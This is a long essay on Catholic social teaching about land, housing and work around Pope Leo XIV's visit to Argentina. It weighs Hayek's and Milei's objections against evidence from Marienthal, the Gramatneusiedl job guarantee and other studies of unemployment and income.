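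This differs from charity, which concerns what the giver does for someone in need. Leo XIII taught that once people have met their own needs and kept up their position, they must give to the poor from what is left. He called this a duty of charity, not of justice, "save in extreme cases", and said that human law does not enforce it. Francis, however, quoted Gregory the Great, a sixth-century pope, in writing that those who meet the basic needs of the poor are giving them what is already theirs. On this view, an owner who refuses is withholding what belongs to the poor. Leo XIII also thought justice required the State to look after workers' interests so that they would be "housed, clothed, and bodily fit".

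Social justice, as the popes use the term, does not require equal outcomes. Leo XIII thought that unequal fortunes follow naturally from differences in ability and health, and that this inequality benefits society. Leo XIV's definition sets a minimum that everyone should reach and does not forbid some people from having much more, although he and Francis both condemn extreme inequality.

The American economist Henry George thought this conceded too much. In *The Condition of Labor*, his open letter to Leo XIII, he compared the earth to property that a father leaves equally to his children. They may assign a house or a field to one child only if all of them still benefit equally. George wanted owners to keep their land and the State to tax away its rental value. His objection is a good one, because it is not obvious why a gift to everyone should entitle each person only to enough. The popes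 could answer that God gave the earth "for the sustenance" of all, in John Paul II's phrase, which suggests that everyone should have enough, not that everyone should have an equal share.

Calling housing a demand of social justice doesn't make it a right that someone can enforce in court. Argentina's constitution promises access to decent housing, but a family without a home can't normally obtain one by suing. In 2012 the Supreme Court did order the city of Buenos Aires to house a homeless mother and her disabled son. The judges reasoned that such rights usually need legislation to take effect, but that courts can secure a minimum for people in extreme need. Leo XIV told the movements in Rome that their initiatives could become public policies and social rights. The 2018 law on informal settlements is an example, since it drew on a survey the movements had helped carry out.

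### What "sacred rights" adds

When Francis and Leo called land, housing and work sacred rights, they were also claiming that these rights come from the dignity God gave each person. If so, no parliament created them and none can abolish them. Calling them rights also means that people may insist on land or a home instead of hoping for a favour.

But the phrase does not specify how much land or what kind of home people are due, or who must provide them. In an essay on the economic rights in the United Nations' 1948 declaration, Hayek objected that a right to work or housing means nothing unless an identifiable person or body has a duty to supply it. Leo XIV partly shares this worry, warning in *Magnifica humanitas* against declaring rights in a purely formal sense while violations continue.

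The popes assign the duty to many parties. Leo XIII gave parts of it to rulers, employers and owners, and in *Laborem exercens* John Paul II added the "indirect employer", meaning all the institutions and policies that shape working conditions. Francis argued in *Fratelli tutti* that a country's goods also belong to needy foreigners. When so many share a duty, each can wait for the others to act. The most defensible reading is that the State must arrange institutions so that people can obtain land, housing and work, while everyone else must contribute their part. On this reading, a landowner with a spare field must pay taxes and comply with a fair land reform, but does not owe the field to any particular landless farmer.

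Calling land, housing and work sacred also gives no guidance when they conflict, for example when a city needs farmland for housing. In *Fratelli tutti*, Francis called employment "the biggest issue", but as a political priority rather than a rule for deciding such cases.

### Hayek's objection

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek rejected the idea in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). He argued that only human conduct can be just or unjust. On this view, a dealer who cheats a waste picker on the weight of her cardboard treats her unjustly. If the price of cardboard falls because factories need fewer boxes, she may lose just as much, but nobody has wronged her. Market incomes result from millions of separate decisions and no one distributes them, so Hayek thought the result could not be unjust. He also feared that a government which tried to give every group what it deserved would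 have to control more and more of economic life.

He accepted a minimum income for people who could not support themselves in the market, but he rejected the idea that such help corrects an injustice.

Leo XIV agrees with part of this. He writes in *Magnifica humanitas* that economic and cultural systems can produce inequality "almost automatically", without a wrong choice by any individual. But people write the laws on property, tenancy and employment, and they can often see what those laws do. Choosing to keep a harmful rule they could change is conduct, and by Hayek's own standard it can be unjust. John Paul II similarly insisted that structures of sin always go back to the acts of individuals, including those who could have removed an evil and did nothing.

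Hayek thought that rules could be just or unjust, which narrows his disagreement with the popes. He wanted general rules that apply to everyone and give a person picked at random the best possible chances. The popes also want those rules to secure a minimum for each actual person, and they regard a failure to do so as a wrong.

His objection is strongest against the demand for work. A legislature can protect tenants or extend pensions to street vendors, but it can't make employers want to hire every jobless person. The objection is weakest for land, at least in Argentina. After the army's campaigns against indigenous peoples in the late 1870s and the 1880s, the government transferred millions of hectares to a small number of buyers, financiers and officers. Officials decided who got that land, so Leo XIV's view that justice should also repair the effects of colonialism and violence applies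 directly here.

### Milei's objection

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, President Javier Milei argued that social justice is itself unjust because the State funds it with taxes, which it collects by coercion. Jean Flores Quintana, a columnist hostile to Milei, puts the view more bluntly in *Tierra, techo y trabajo* (2026), published in the Chilean El Ciudadano, writing that Milei considers social justice an aberration and a theft.

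Milei could find some support in *Rerum novarum*. Leo XIII also accused the socialists of wanting to rob lawful owners, and he thought cultivating land gives a person a right to it. But he listed fair taxation as one of the features of a well-run State and wrote that the poor depend on public help more than the rich do.

The argument from coercion would also rule out more than most people would want, because the taxes that pay for police and courts are compulsory too, and owners rely on both to protect their property. Milei accepts this in theory, since he describes himself as an anarcho-capitalist, someone who thinks private arrangements could replace the State. As president, however, he collects taxes and spends them, so he needs some other reason why the State may tax people to protect property but not to provide housing.

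The Catholic reply is that the owner never wholly owned what such a tax takes, because the property always carried a social mortgage. This reply depends on the belief that God gave the earth to everyone, and Milei's supporters may not see why that belief should bind a taxpayer who doesn't share it. The argument also has secular versions, such as John Locke's condition that someone who takes land from nature should leave "enough, and as good" for others. Economic data can't settle whether ownership comes with obligations to strangers or whether people acquire such obligations only by agreeing to them, which is the main disagreement.

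They can help with Milei's other claim, that free markets do more for the poor than redistribution does. The popes' answer to this claim is fairly limited. Francis acknowledged in *Fratelli tutti* that reducing inequality requires economic growth, but neither he nor Leo XIV compared the results of different policies in any detail.

### A settlement on private land

An occupation near Buenos Aires shows what the argument implies in practice. In 1981, during Argentina's last dictatorship, about 1,800 families who had organised through a Catholic chapel moved on to vacant land in San Francisco Solano, south of the capital. Some had lost their homes when the military government demolished shanty towns in the city. The families believed the State owned the land, but it had private owners. In 1984, after democracy returned, the provincial legislature voted to expropriate it, compensate the owners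 and give the plots to the families.

According to the Catholic argument, the owners had a valid title. A general duty to house people does not allow anyone in need to take whatever field they choose, although Leo XIII's exception for extreme cases might cover families whose homes the government had just destroyed. Once the families had settled, evicting them without alternative housing would have left them homeless again. Francis wrote in *Laudato si'* that authorities should develop shanty towns rather than raze them, and should offer decent alternatives to people they have to move.

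The social mortgage applies to all property, so the few people who happened to own this field should not have to bear the whole cost of housing 1,800 families. Expropriation with fair compensation spreads the cost among taxpayers and turns the occupiers into owners. That second effect would have appealed to Leo XIII, who wanted the law to help as many workers as possible acquire property.

Some of the owners accepted the compensation and others fought it in court, so some families received titles while their neighbours waited for years. *Property Rights for the Poor* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2010) used this accident to compare the two groups. Families with titles invested more in their houses, had smaller households and kept their children in education longer, but their access to credit barely improved. *The Formation of Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2007) found that they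 also held more favourable views of the free market. These results support the Institute of Economic Affairs' point that insecure property rights hurt the poor most. In this case Francis's demand for secure housing and the free-market case for property led to much the same policy.

Milei could still object to making taxpayers fund the compensation, and a follower of Hayek could ask what would stop the next occupation. The 2018 law tried to discourage new occupations by covering only settlements on the official register. It also suspended evictions from those settlements for two years, but in 2022 Congress extended the suspension to ten years and admitted newer settlements, which weakened the deterrent. Meanwhile, an owner could have neither the land nor the compensation. If the land was a retired couple's only savings, the Catholic argument supports them too, because they are bearing a cost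 that everyone should share.

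## Why losing work is said to wound dignity

Leo said in Buenos Aires that unemployment gravely wounds people's dignity as well as taking away their income. If he is right, even generous unemployment benefits can't fully make up for losing a job. He did not argue the point at length, but the reasoning behind it comes from *Laborem exercens*, the encyclical he quoted near the start of his speech.

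### The theory of work in *Laborem exercens*

John Paul II (1981) set out a full theory of work in *Laborem exercens*. He wrote it for the ninetieth anniversary of *Rerum novarum* in May but did not publish it until September, because a gunman shot him in St Peter's Square two days before the anniversary. He had worked in a quarry and a chemical plant during the German occupation of Poland. The independent Polish trade union Solidarity was a year old when the encyclical appeared.

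John Paul II used "work" to mean any human activity, manual or intellectual, whatever its circumstances, so it includes much more than paid employment. In the preface to *Laborem exercens* he wrote that only human beings are capable of it. On his account, a beaver building a dam to stay alive isn't working, because work requires someone who can plan, choose and take responsibility.

In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image and tells them to fill the earth and subdue it. John Paul II used this passage as the basis for his idea that work is a share in creation. He applied the idea to even the most ordinary jobs, so a baker or bus driver who supports a family and serves their neighbours takes part in creation.

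He then distinguished two sides of work. The "objective" side is what people produce and the techniques they use. The "subjective" side is the person who does the work and what working does for that person. A loaf of bread is worth the same whoever baked it, but baking it also exercised the baker's skill and judgement and let her provide for her children. John Paul II gave priority to the subjective side. He held that work exists for the person and that its worth depends above all on the fact that a person does it. A street sweeper's work therefore has the same basic dignity as a surgeon's, though he accepted that the results can differ in value. Leo made the same point in Buenos Aires when he said work should help the person who does it develop fully.

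The priority of labour over capital follows from the same distinction. By capital John Paul II meant natural resources and the tools, machines and buildings that people use to produce things. He ranked labour above capital because workers are the ones who act in production, while machines are only their instruments, and because machines are the result of earlier work. He allowed private ownership of factories but held that owners must use them to serve labour. He suggested that workers might share in ownership, management or profits. He also rejected state ownership when it merely hands control to a group of officials.

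The second reason is weaker. Earlier workers did build today's machines, but someone paid them for it, and it isn't clear why their effort should give a present employee any claim on the result. The first reason is stronger because a machine has no interests, but its owner, who may be a retired teacher with savings in a pension fund, is a person too. The priority of labour doesn't settle a dispute between her and the employee, but it does rule out treating the employee as one more input, to keep or discard purely on cost. In *Laborem exercens* John Paul II welcomed technical progress on the same condition, that it must not deprive workers of their dignity and rights.

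### From the dignity of work to the harm of unemployment

These ideas lead to Leo's claim about unemployment in five steps:

1. God made human beings in his image, and they live up to this partly by making things and caring for each other.
2. Work is one of the main ways in which they do so.
3. In a modern economy, most adults need a job in order to work in this sense.
4. People who lose a job against their will and can't find another therefore lose more than their pay.
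5. A society that could offer them work and fails to do so treats them as people it has no use for, and this wounds their dignity.

The first step is a matter of faith, but it has secular counterparts. Marx also thought that people realise themselves by shaping the world through labour. Someone who accepts neither view may still agree that a good life includes using one's abilities to benefit others.

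The second step is plausible as long as it includes the words "one of". Aristotle thought that people work for the sake of leisure, and that a life of manual labour leaves too little room for virtue. Josef Pieper, a German Catholic philosopher, argued in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948) that worship and contemplation matter more than work. John Paul II's view allows for this, since he pointed out that God also rested.

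The third step is the most open to doubt, because it describes a particular kind of society. It was close to true for a man in a factory town in 1930, but it is less true for a mother with three small children or a pensioner who runs a parish library. It is also hard to reconcile with John Paul II's own broad definition of work, under which a person with no job may be working all day.

An essay on the website Catholic Stand makes a different criticism of *Magnifica humanitas*. It argues that work in Genesis is first of all service to God, and that Leo does not connect work closely enough with his account of how people give themselves to others. The essay concludes that losing work threatens the setting in which people form their identity and learn responsibility. But if work is mainly service to God, it is hard to see why it should need an employer, so this criticism makes the third step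 harder to defend.

The fourth step is a factual claim, and researchers have tested it. The fifth depends on someone being responsible for the loss of work, as Leo's word *depriving* suggests. That fits a government that tolerates mass unemployment for years, as part of what Francis called the throwaway culture, but it does not obviously fit a small firm that closes after losing its customers. The firm's workers may suffer just as much without anyone having insulted them.

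### A machine and a wage for life

People who lose their jobs usually lose income, a chance to contribute and social standing all at once, so it's hard to tell which loss hurts most. An imaginary case can separate the three losses.

Suppose a bottling plant in Córdoba replaces Ana, who has run one of its filling lines for twenty years, with a machine that fills just as many bottles. The company keeps paying her full wage, adjusted for inflation, for life and asks for nothing in return. If work mattered only for its product and its pay, Ana would have no reason to regret the change.

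Some of them would be right to. If she found the line dull and wanted time for her grandchildren or the neighbourhood choir, she is better off, and in John Paul II's sense she is still working. But suppose that filling bottles was what she was good at, that no other employer wants her and that nobody at home needs her care. Then she still has her income, but she has lost, through no choice of her own, the chance to contribute with her skill.

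Losing respect is separate from losing the chance to contribute. If the company made the same offer to the whole town, nobody would look down on Ana for not having a job, but she still couldn't use her skill for anyone's benefit. Suppose instead that the company kept her on at a control panel without telling her it was connected to nothing. She would have colleagues, a routine and her neighbours' respect. Most people in her place would still be dismayed to learn that the panel did nothing, which suggests that they care about contributing and not only about the respect it brings.

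Ana has also lost some power. While she ran the line, she could strike or resign, so the company had a reason to listen to her. Now it needs nothing from her, and her payments depend on the company keeping its promise. A union leader in Leo's audience would probably have noticed this first.

The case supports a limited version of Leo's claim. Losing a job can harm people even if they lose no money, but how much depends on what else they can do and whether they wanted to leave.

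### Marienthal and Jahoda's five benefits

The best-known study of unemployment is *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Marienthal, a village near Vienna, depended on a single textile mill, which closed at the start of the Great Depression. The researchers found that nobody had a job in about three quarters of the village's 478 families.

The villagers now had plenty of time, but they did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The researchers also watched people walk down the main street, and 46 of 68 men stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 50 women. The women had households to run and were in a hurry, and the researchers wrote that these women were unpaid rather than unemployed.

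Jahoda spent much of her later career explaining what the men had lost. In a 1982 book she argued that employment provides five things besides pay: a daily structure, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a recognised place in society, and regular activity. She called these benefits "latent" because employers don't set out to provide them. A cloth factory, for example, gives its workers a reason to get up early as a side effect of production.

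The Marienthal study can't show how much these benefits matter compared with money, because the villagers had lost both. The researchers' figures suggest that money mattered a good deal. Families whose attitude they classed as "unbroken" had a monthly income of 34 schillings per adult or equivalent, compared with 19 for those they classed as "apathetic".

### The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024 the public employment service of Lower Austria guaranteed a job there to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who had helped to design the scheme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

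The researchers matched the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and drew lots to decide who in each pair would start work in December 2020 and who in April 2021, after about eight weeks of training. They surveyed both groups in February, when only the first was in work. Some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they did carpentry, gardening, childcare and renovation. Everyone earned at least the minimum wage set by collective agreement, and people who could only manage part-time hours or certain tasks got jobs to suit them. Participants could turn down a job without losing their benefits, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

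Kasy and Lehner measured the benefits of work on a 0-to-1 index based on Jahoda's list. The group in work scored 0.675, compared with 0.568 for the group still waiting, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Well-being was also higher in the group in work, at 0.73 against 0.58. Symptoms of anxiety and depression hardly differed between the groups.

| Part of the index | In work | Still waiting | Difference |
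|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.641 | 0.442 | 0.199 |
| Social recognition | 0.753 | 0.615 | 0.138 |
| Activity | 0.667 | 0.555 | 0.111 |
| Social interaction | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.085 |
| Collective purpose | 0.616 | 0.553 | 0.063 |
| Time structure | 0.721 | 0.670 | 0.050 |

Financial strain, which isn't one of Jahoda's five benefits, improved the most. Those five still rose by 0.09 on average, so money does not directly account for the whole result. But only 21 people in one group and 22 in the other answered these questions, and the last three differences in the table could well be due to chance.

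A bigger problem for Leo's claim is that the scheme raised pay and provided work at the same time. Average monthly income rose from €888 to €1,280. Someone who can afford to buy a round of coffee may feel more respected for that reason alone. The experiment shows that decent, voluntary jobs with better pay help long-term unemployed people, but not how much the work itself helped.

A year later, participants still scored 0.13 higher on the index than similar unemployed people in nearby towns. Over the three and a half years, they spent an average of 771 days in employment, compared with 216 for the people in those towns. Short-term unemployment did not rise, so there was no sign that the guaranteed jobs had pushed other residents out of theirs. The scheme increased public spending on each participant by 28%, from €850 to €1,092 a month.

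### What happens when people get only the money

Researchers tested the effects of cash alone in a large American experiment. From late 2020, they gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced employment by about 2 percentage points and work by about 1.3 hours a week. Most of the freed time went to leisure. A companion paper on health (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reported that stress fell markedly in the first year, but that this effect had faded by the second.

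Recipients did not give up work in large numbers, and a substantial income did not bring lasting relief from stress. But the payments came on top of whatever people earned, and $1,000 a month is far from a full wage. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone in Ana's position, who has lost her job but not her income.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to a small job, to a weekly payment of about the same value without a job, or to neither. The job improved mental well-being, but the cash alone did not. The researchers later offered some of the workers the chance to continue without pay, and two thirds were willing. The benefits were concentrated among men. The refugees also had few other ways to fill their days, so the effect may be smaller where people have more to do.

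*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) examined the role of social standing by following Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Although they still had no job and their daily lives changed little, they became much more satisfied with life, while people who retired from a job did not. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects pensioners to work, so retiring ends the shame of being unemployed.

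The studies support the fourth step of the argument, that unemployment harms people in ways money doesn't fully repair. But the German result fits poorly with a theory that centres on creative activity, because these people felt better without doing any more work than before. Much of the harm seems to come from how other people regard the unemployed, which a society could change without creating jobs.

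### Degrading jobs

Much paid work does little for the people who do it. The Dialog's *During Argentina visit, Pope Leo highlights dignity of work* (2026) describes Mirta Franco Godoy, who had seven people to feed when Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001. Her family had lived on odd jobs and sewing. When that no longer brought in enough, she began collecting cardboard from the rubbish to make ends meet, not to share in creation.

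A bad job can also be worse for mental health than unemployment. Butterworth and colleagues (2011) used an Australian survey that followed the same people for several years. They counted a job as poor if it was insecure, very demanding or badly paid for the effort, or if it left the worker little control. People who moved from unemployment into the worst jobs lost 5.6 points on a mental health scale, while those who stayed unemployed lost 1.0 and those who moved into good jobs gained 3.3.

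John Paul II wrote that people can use work to oppress others, and gave forced labour in camps as an example. His theory also sets a standard for judging bad jobs, since an employer who wears workers out to increase output has put the product before the person. Leo applies the same standard to pay. In *Magnifica humanitas*, quoted in *Definiciones de León XIV sobre el trabajo, la justicia social* (Abel, 2026), he says the just wage shows whether an employer treats a worker as a person or merely as a production cost.

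This answer is sound, but it limits what Leo can claim. If dignity requires *good* work, a government that pushes people into any available job to improve its employment figures has not met his demand. Godoy's later career shows how a job can become better. The Dialog pictures her in November 2026 among bales of plastic at a recycling plant in Lomas de Zamora, south of the capital. Waste picking is still hard and dirty, but the pickers' organisations have improved it by making it safer and winning it some public respect, not by persuading the pickers that it was already dignified.

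### Work without pay

Leo had already partly accepted the objection that unpaid care is work too. In Buenos Aires he praised neighbourhood childcare and the discreet, self-sacrificing work of running a home, both of which fit John Paul II's definition of work. *Laborem exercens* also mentions women who carry the daily burden of a household, sometimes without recognition even from their own families.

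In *Eso que llaman amor* (Fernández Fuks, 2026), on the feminist site LatFem, Sol Prieto cites figures from Argentina's statistics institute that unpaid care would be worth 19.5% of the country's output if someone paid for it. That is more than manufacturing, at 13.1%, or commerce, at 14.5%. Argentines spend about 127 million hours a day on this work, and women do 96 million of them. Women average six and a half hours a day and men a little under four. In homes with two children, women do more than ten hours a day.

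Prieto welcomes Leo's attention to the subject but argues that women do most of this work because of cultural norms and political decisions, not natural inclination. Praise for self-sacrifice can make an unfair division of labour look like a virtue. Leo seems to have seen this danger, because later in the trip, in Lima, he criticised the unequal sharing of housework and a *machista* mentality. Prieto also asks what these principles would mean inside the Church.

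Leo's praise of housework conflicts with the sentence that El Pregonero quotes, in which he said roughly that having no job cancels a person's capacity to contribute. If a mother at home is already working in the full sense, she can contribute without a job, as the women of Marienthal did. Such women usually lack an income of their own, a pension and public recognition. It would be more accurate to say that unemployment takes away *one* important way of contributing, and that it does most harm to people who have no other.

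### People who cannot or no longer work

Catholic teaching holds that people without jobs, including babies, many disabled people and most people over seventy, have as much dignity as anyone else. *Dignitas infinita*, a 2024 declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, distinguishes several meanings of the word. "Ontological" dignity belongs to every person because they exist and God loves them, and nobody can lose it. "Social" dignity concerns people's living conditions, which can be unworthy of them.

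The distinction explains how unemployment could wound a dignity that no one can take away. Torture is monstrous because the victim's worth remains. In the same way, people who have been out of work for years matter as much as ever, but others treat them as if they did not. So work is one of the things people are owed because they already have dignity, rather than the source of it.

John Paul II wrote that disabled people have the same rights as anyone else, and that it would be unworthy to admit only fully able people to work. This forbids employers to exclude disabled people, but it does not imply that those who cannot work are worth less. El Ancasti's *León XIV reclamó por inclusión, empleo y políticas sociales* reports that Leo also defended the rights of people with disabilities on the day he spoke at the university.

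Everyday Catholic rhetoric about work is often less consistent than the teaching. A slogan such as "work gives dignity" suggests to a man in a wheelchair or a retired cleaner that they have less dignity. The German retirement study shows how much people suffer from such messages, so Leo's listeners would do well to repeat the teaching's more careful wording.

### Francis's basic income and shorter working week

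Leo put jobs first both in Buenos Aires and in *Dilexi te*. Francis had gone further in Genoa in 2017, when he told workers at the steelworks that a monthly cheque from the State does not solve the problem, and that the goal must be "work for all" and not "income for all".

The universal basic wage that Francis suggested in his Easter letter of April 2020 was easy to square with what he had said in Genoa three years earlier, although it seemed to be the cheque he had argued against there. He presented the wage as recognition for the essential tasks that informal workers already performed. A waste picker or a community cook would receive it *for* her work, and Argentina's wage supplement of 2016 was meant to operate in much the same way.

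In *Let Us Dream*, the book he published at the end of that year, Francis went further and proposed exploring an unconditional payment to all citizens. He argued that it would let people refuse jobs that trap them in poverty and combine paid work with unpaid service to their communities. In his video message of October 2021, he called for a basic income so that everyone could obtain the necessities of life. He also proposed a shorter working day to let more people into the labour market. In the nineteenth century people had worked twelve hours or more, he said, and nothing collapsed when they won the eight-hour day.

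An unconditional income also goes to people who do no work, so it can't be justified as a wage. Catholic teaching offers another justification in the universal destination of goods, a principle John Paul II used to explain why society must support the unemployed. On this view, people are owed the means to live whether or not they work, which a basic income provides, and also a chance to contribute, which a job provides. Francis said much the same in 2021, when he called his two proposals necessary but not sufficient.

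So the proposals are compatible with putting jobs first, as long as governments do not treat the payment as a reason to stop caring about employment. A basic income could even improve jobs, because employers who offer degrading work would find it harder to recruit people who can afford to refuse it. The American trial offers only weak support for this. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, though a payment that ends after three years may not give people the confidence to hold out for a better job.

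In a 2023 presentation of the Austrian experiment, Kasy and Lehner described job guarantees and basic income as the two leading contenders for a new kind of safety net. A rich country might afford some of each, but Argentina would probably have to choose. Leo's reasoning supports a job guarantee for people who want work and can't find it, provided the jobs are useful and voluntary, as they were in Gramatneusiedl. It supports cash for people who already work without pay, such as a mother who works ten hours a day at home.

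The evidence on shorter hours is discouraging, although they look like the proposal that best fits Leo's priorities because they are meant to share out jobs. German unions negotiated a shorter working week in the 1980s with the same aim, and Hunt (1999), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, found higher hourly wages but little sign of new jobs. Sharing work fails if employers can't easily replace one person's hours with another's, or if labour becomes too expensive. A legal limit on hours would also do little for the movements Francis was addressing, because it binds employers and a street vendor, for example, doesn't have one. She would gain more from the wage he proposed in 2020, which would pay her for the work she already does.

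## The throwaway culture

Francis used the phrase "throwaway culture" (*cultura del descarte*) for a society that treats people as disposable when it does not find them useful. This idea underlies much of what Leo said about unemployment in Buenos Aires. It also gives a reason to worry about automation besides the harm to dignity, because workers nobody needs have little power to defend themselves.

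### From Aparecida to *Fratelli tutti*

The best-known statement of the idea is in section 53 of *Evangelii gaudium*, the apostolic exhortation that Francis published in November 2013, eight months after his election. He wrote that an economy of exclusion "kills", and asked why it is news when the stock market loses two points but not when an elderly homeless person dies of exposure. He argued that society now regards human beings as consumer goods to use and throw away, and called this something new, beyond exploitation and oppression. In his account, exploited people are at the bottom of society or on its edge, while the excluded are "leftovers" who are no longer part of it.

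Much of the passage came from the final document of the Latin American bishops' 2007 meeting at Aparecida, Brazil. The future Pope Francis chaired the committee that drafted it. The document contains almost the same sentences, but it says that the excluded are not *only* exploited, and Francis dropped the "only". The bishops' version is more accurate, because a waste picker can be both excluded and exploited if no employer wants to hire her and a dealer underpays her for her cardboard.

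In *Laudato si'* (2015), Francis argued that the throwaway culture both harms excluded people and quickly turns things into rubbish. In *Fratelli tutti* (2020), he named more of the discarded, including the poor, disabled people, the unborn and the elderly, some of whom had died alone in the pandemic. He also wrote that an obsession with cutting labour costs discards people by causing unemployment, which spreads poverty.

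In the human cases that the phrase "throwaway culture" covers, such as abortion and redundancies, how much someone counts depends on how useful they are to others. The phrase also covers waste paper, so it may seem too broad to explain any of these.

### Exploiting people and having no use for them

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright gave a more exact version of the distinction in *Class Counts* (1997). On his account, one group exploits another if it is better off because the other is worse off, keeps the other away from an important resource, such as land or machinery, and takes part of what the other's labour produces. If only the first two conditions are met, there is oppression without exploitation. Exploiters depend on the people they exploit, so they have to keep them alive and more or less willing to work. Oppressors who want only the resource would lose nothing if their victims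 disappeared. Wright compared South Africa under apartheid, where white employers relied on black workers, with North America, where European settlers wanted indigenous people's land and had little use for their labour.

This is why being discarded can be worse than being exploited. The economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1962 that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared to "the misery of not being exploited at all".

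Marx thought the unemployed were useful to employers as a "reserve army" that kept wages down, because employers could threaten to replace anyone who asked for more. But the Argentine sociologist José Nun argued in 1969 that large firms in Latin America needed only a small part of this reserve. He called the rest a "marginal mass", whose presence made no difference to those firms. Nun's term is close to Francis's "leftovers", but Nun also gave an economic explanation, which *Evangelii gaudium* lacks.

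### Did Leo use the phrase at the university?

According to Famiglia Cristiana's summary, Leo said no to the "*cultura dello scarto*", Italian for "throwaway culture". The phrase doesn't appear in the opening part of his official text, up to the principle of human dignity. Kathpress's detailed report on the whole speech doesn't use it either, nor do the quotations in La Arena's *León XIV en la UCA* (2026), an agency report in an Argentine regional newspaper. Famiglia Cristiana was probably summarizing Leo's meaning in Francis's language. The archbishop of Buenos Aires did use the phrase when he welcomed Leo during the visit, and warned of poverty, addiction, loneliness and lack of work, according to La Nueva's *Ante León XIV, Jorge García Cuerva habló de la "cultura del descarte"* (2026).

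The idea was certainly in the speech, whoever chose the words. It is clearest in Leo's remark that taking away people's work plunges them into social exclusion, and in his warning that a company which judges itself only by profit produces exclusion. His complaint that workers are valued only for their efficiency is less clear evidence, because he made it in a sentence about exploitation, but the same attitude can lead to both exploitation and exclusion. An employer who values a packer only for her speed will push her to work faster while she is the cheapest way to fill boxes, and will dismiss her when a machine becomes cheaper.

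*Magnifica humanitas* extends the criticism to how people see themselves. A presentation on the encyclical by Spain's Universidad de Navarra quotes Leo's warning that when efficiency becomes the measure of worth, people are tempted to treat themselves as projects to optimise. He also writes, in the Vatican's text of the encyclical, that technology is not in itself hostile to the person.

### The Pequeño Cottolengo in Claypole

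On the morning of the university speech, Leo visited the Pequeño Cottolengo Don Orione, a Catholic home in Claypole, south of Buenos Aires. Correo's *Sus vidas no son un peso, son una bendición* (2026) reports that 410 disabled adults live there. Two residents, Marta and Norma, told him about their lives. EWTN News' *Pope Leo moved by testimony of woman abandoned as a child* (2026) reports that he was moved by the inner strength of a woman who had been abandoned as a child because of her disability.

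Luigi Orione, the Italian priest who founded the home, wanted it to be a "city of charity". In his greeting, Leo XIV compared it to three places in the life of Jesus. Bethlehem stood for respect for every human life and Bethany for friendship in which nobody is abandoned. Nazareth, where Jesus learned to work, stood for a community that brings people into social life and makes use of their talents. As an example, Leo mentioned a book by Marta. He also quoted John Paul II, who told disabled people in Germany in 1980 that God's love gives every person an infinite dignity.

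Leo told the residents that their lives were a blessing and not a burden. He also said that a nation's progress is measured partly by how it welcomes disabled people, according to Torres Tutiven's *Papa León XIV* (2026). This adds to the standard he set at the university, access to employment, because a country could have full employment and still neglect everyone who is unable to work. That evening, in the cathedral, he asked the bishops to look after the poor, the unemployed and the elderly, according to La Nación's *El Papa reivindicó a Angelelli* (2026). These are largely the people on Francis's list.

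The visit had political meaning because Argentina had been arguing about disability funding for more than a year. Homes and therapy centres depend heavily on State-set fees, whose value inflation had eroded. In July 2025 Congress declared a disability emergency until the end of 2026. The law raised the fees and allowed people to keep a disability pension while holding a registered job, up to an income limit. President Milei vetoed it, saying it would endanger the balanced budget. Congress's budget office had estimated the cost at roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of GDP. Both chambers overrode the veto by early September, but the government suspended the law until Congress said where the money would come from. It did not issue the regulations needed to apply the law until early 2026, after a federal judge ruled against the suspension.

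The government also said that many pensions were fraudulent. The number of disability pensions had risen from about 80,000 in 2003 to more than 1.2 million in 2023, and officials blamed earlier governments for handing them out as political favours. They ordered audits and stopped many payments. Disability organisations replied that genuine claimants had lost their pensions because the audit summonses never reached them. The government weakened its own case in early 2025 by publishing medical criteria that classed some people as "idiots" and "imbeciles", terms it withdrew after protests.

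Such a steep rise in pensions justified checking them, but not letting the fees fall behind inflation, because a home has to pay its carers whether or not some pension claims are fraudulent.

Winfield (2026), in *Pope draws 2.5 million to Mass in Argentina*, called the visit a symbolic rebuke of Milei's austerity. "Symbolic" seems right, because much of the criticism lay in the choice of place. Leo was more direct on the flight back to Rome, when he encouraged Milei to give more consideration to the neediest (Piqué, 2026, *El Papa a la Argentina*).

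Some disability campaigners would also object to the choice of place, since many regard any large residential home as segregation, however kind the staff are. The United Nations convention on disability, which Argentina ratified in 2008, gives disabled people the right to live in the community and choose where they live. Leo's description of Nazareth supports that aim of community living, but it is hard to tell from a papal visit how far the Cottolengo achieves it.

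### How automation weakens a strike

Critics can reasonably complain that "throwaway culture" is moral rhetoric with no account of causes. *Evangelii gaudium* describes and condemns an attitude, but doesn't explain why employers stop needing people they once needed, or why those people can't resist. Basic bargaining theory can explain both.

Suppose a worker's output is worth $1,000 a month to her employer, and she can't afford to work for less than $400. Any wage between these amounts leaves both of them better off than no deal. If she earns $500, a strike costs the employer $500 a month in lost profit, so he has a reason to offer more. Suppose a machine can then do the job for $600 a month. He will no longer pay her more than that, and a strike costs him only $100 a month, because he can switch to the machine. If the price of the machine falls to $300, she loses her bargaining power, because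 replacing her saves him money at any wage she can afford to accept.

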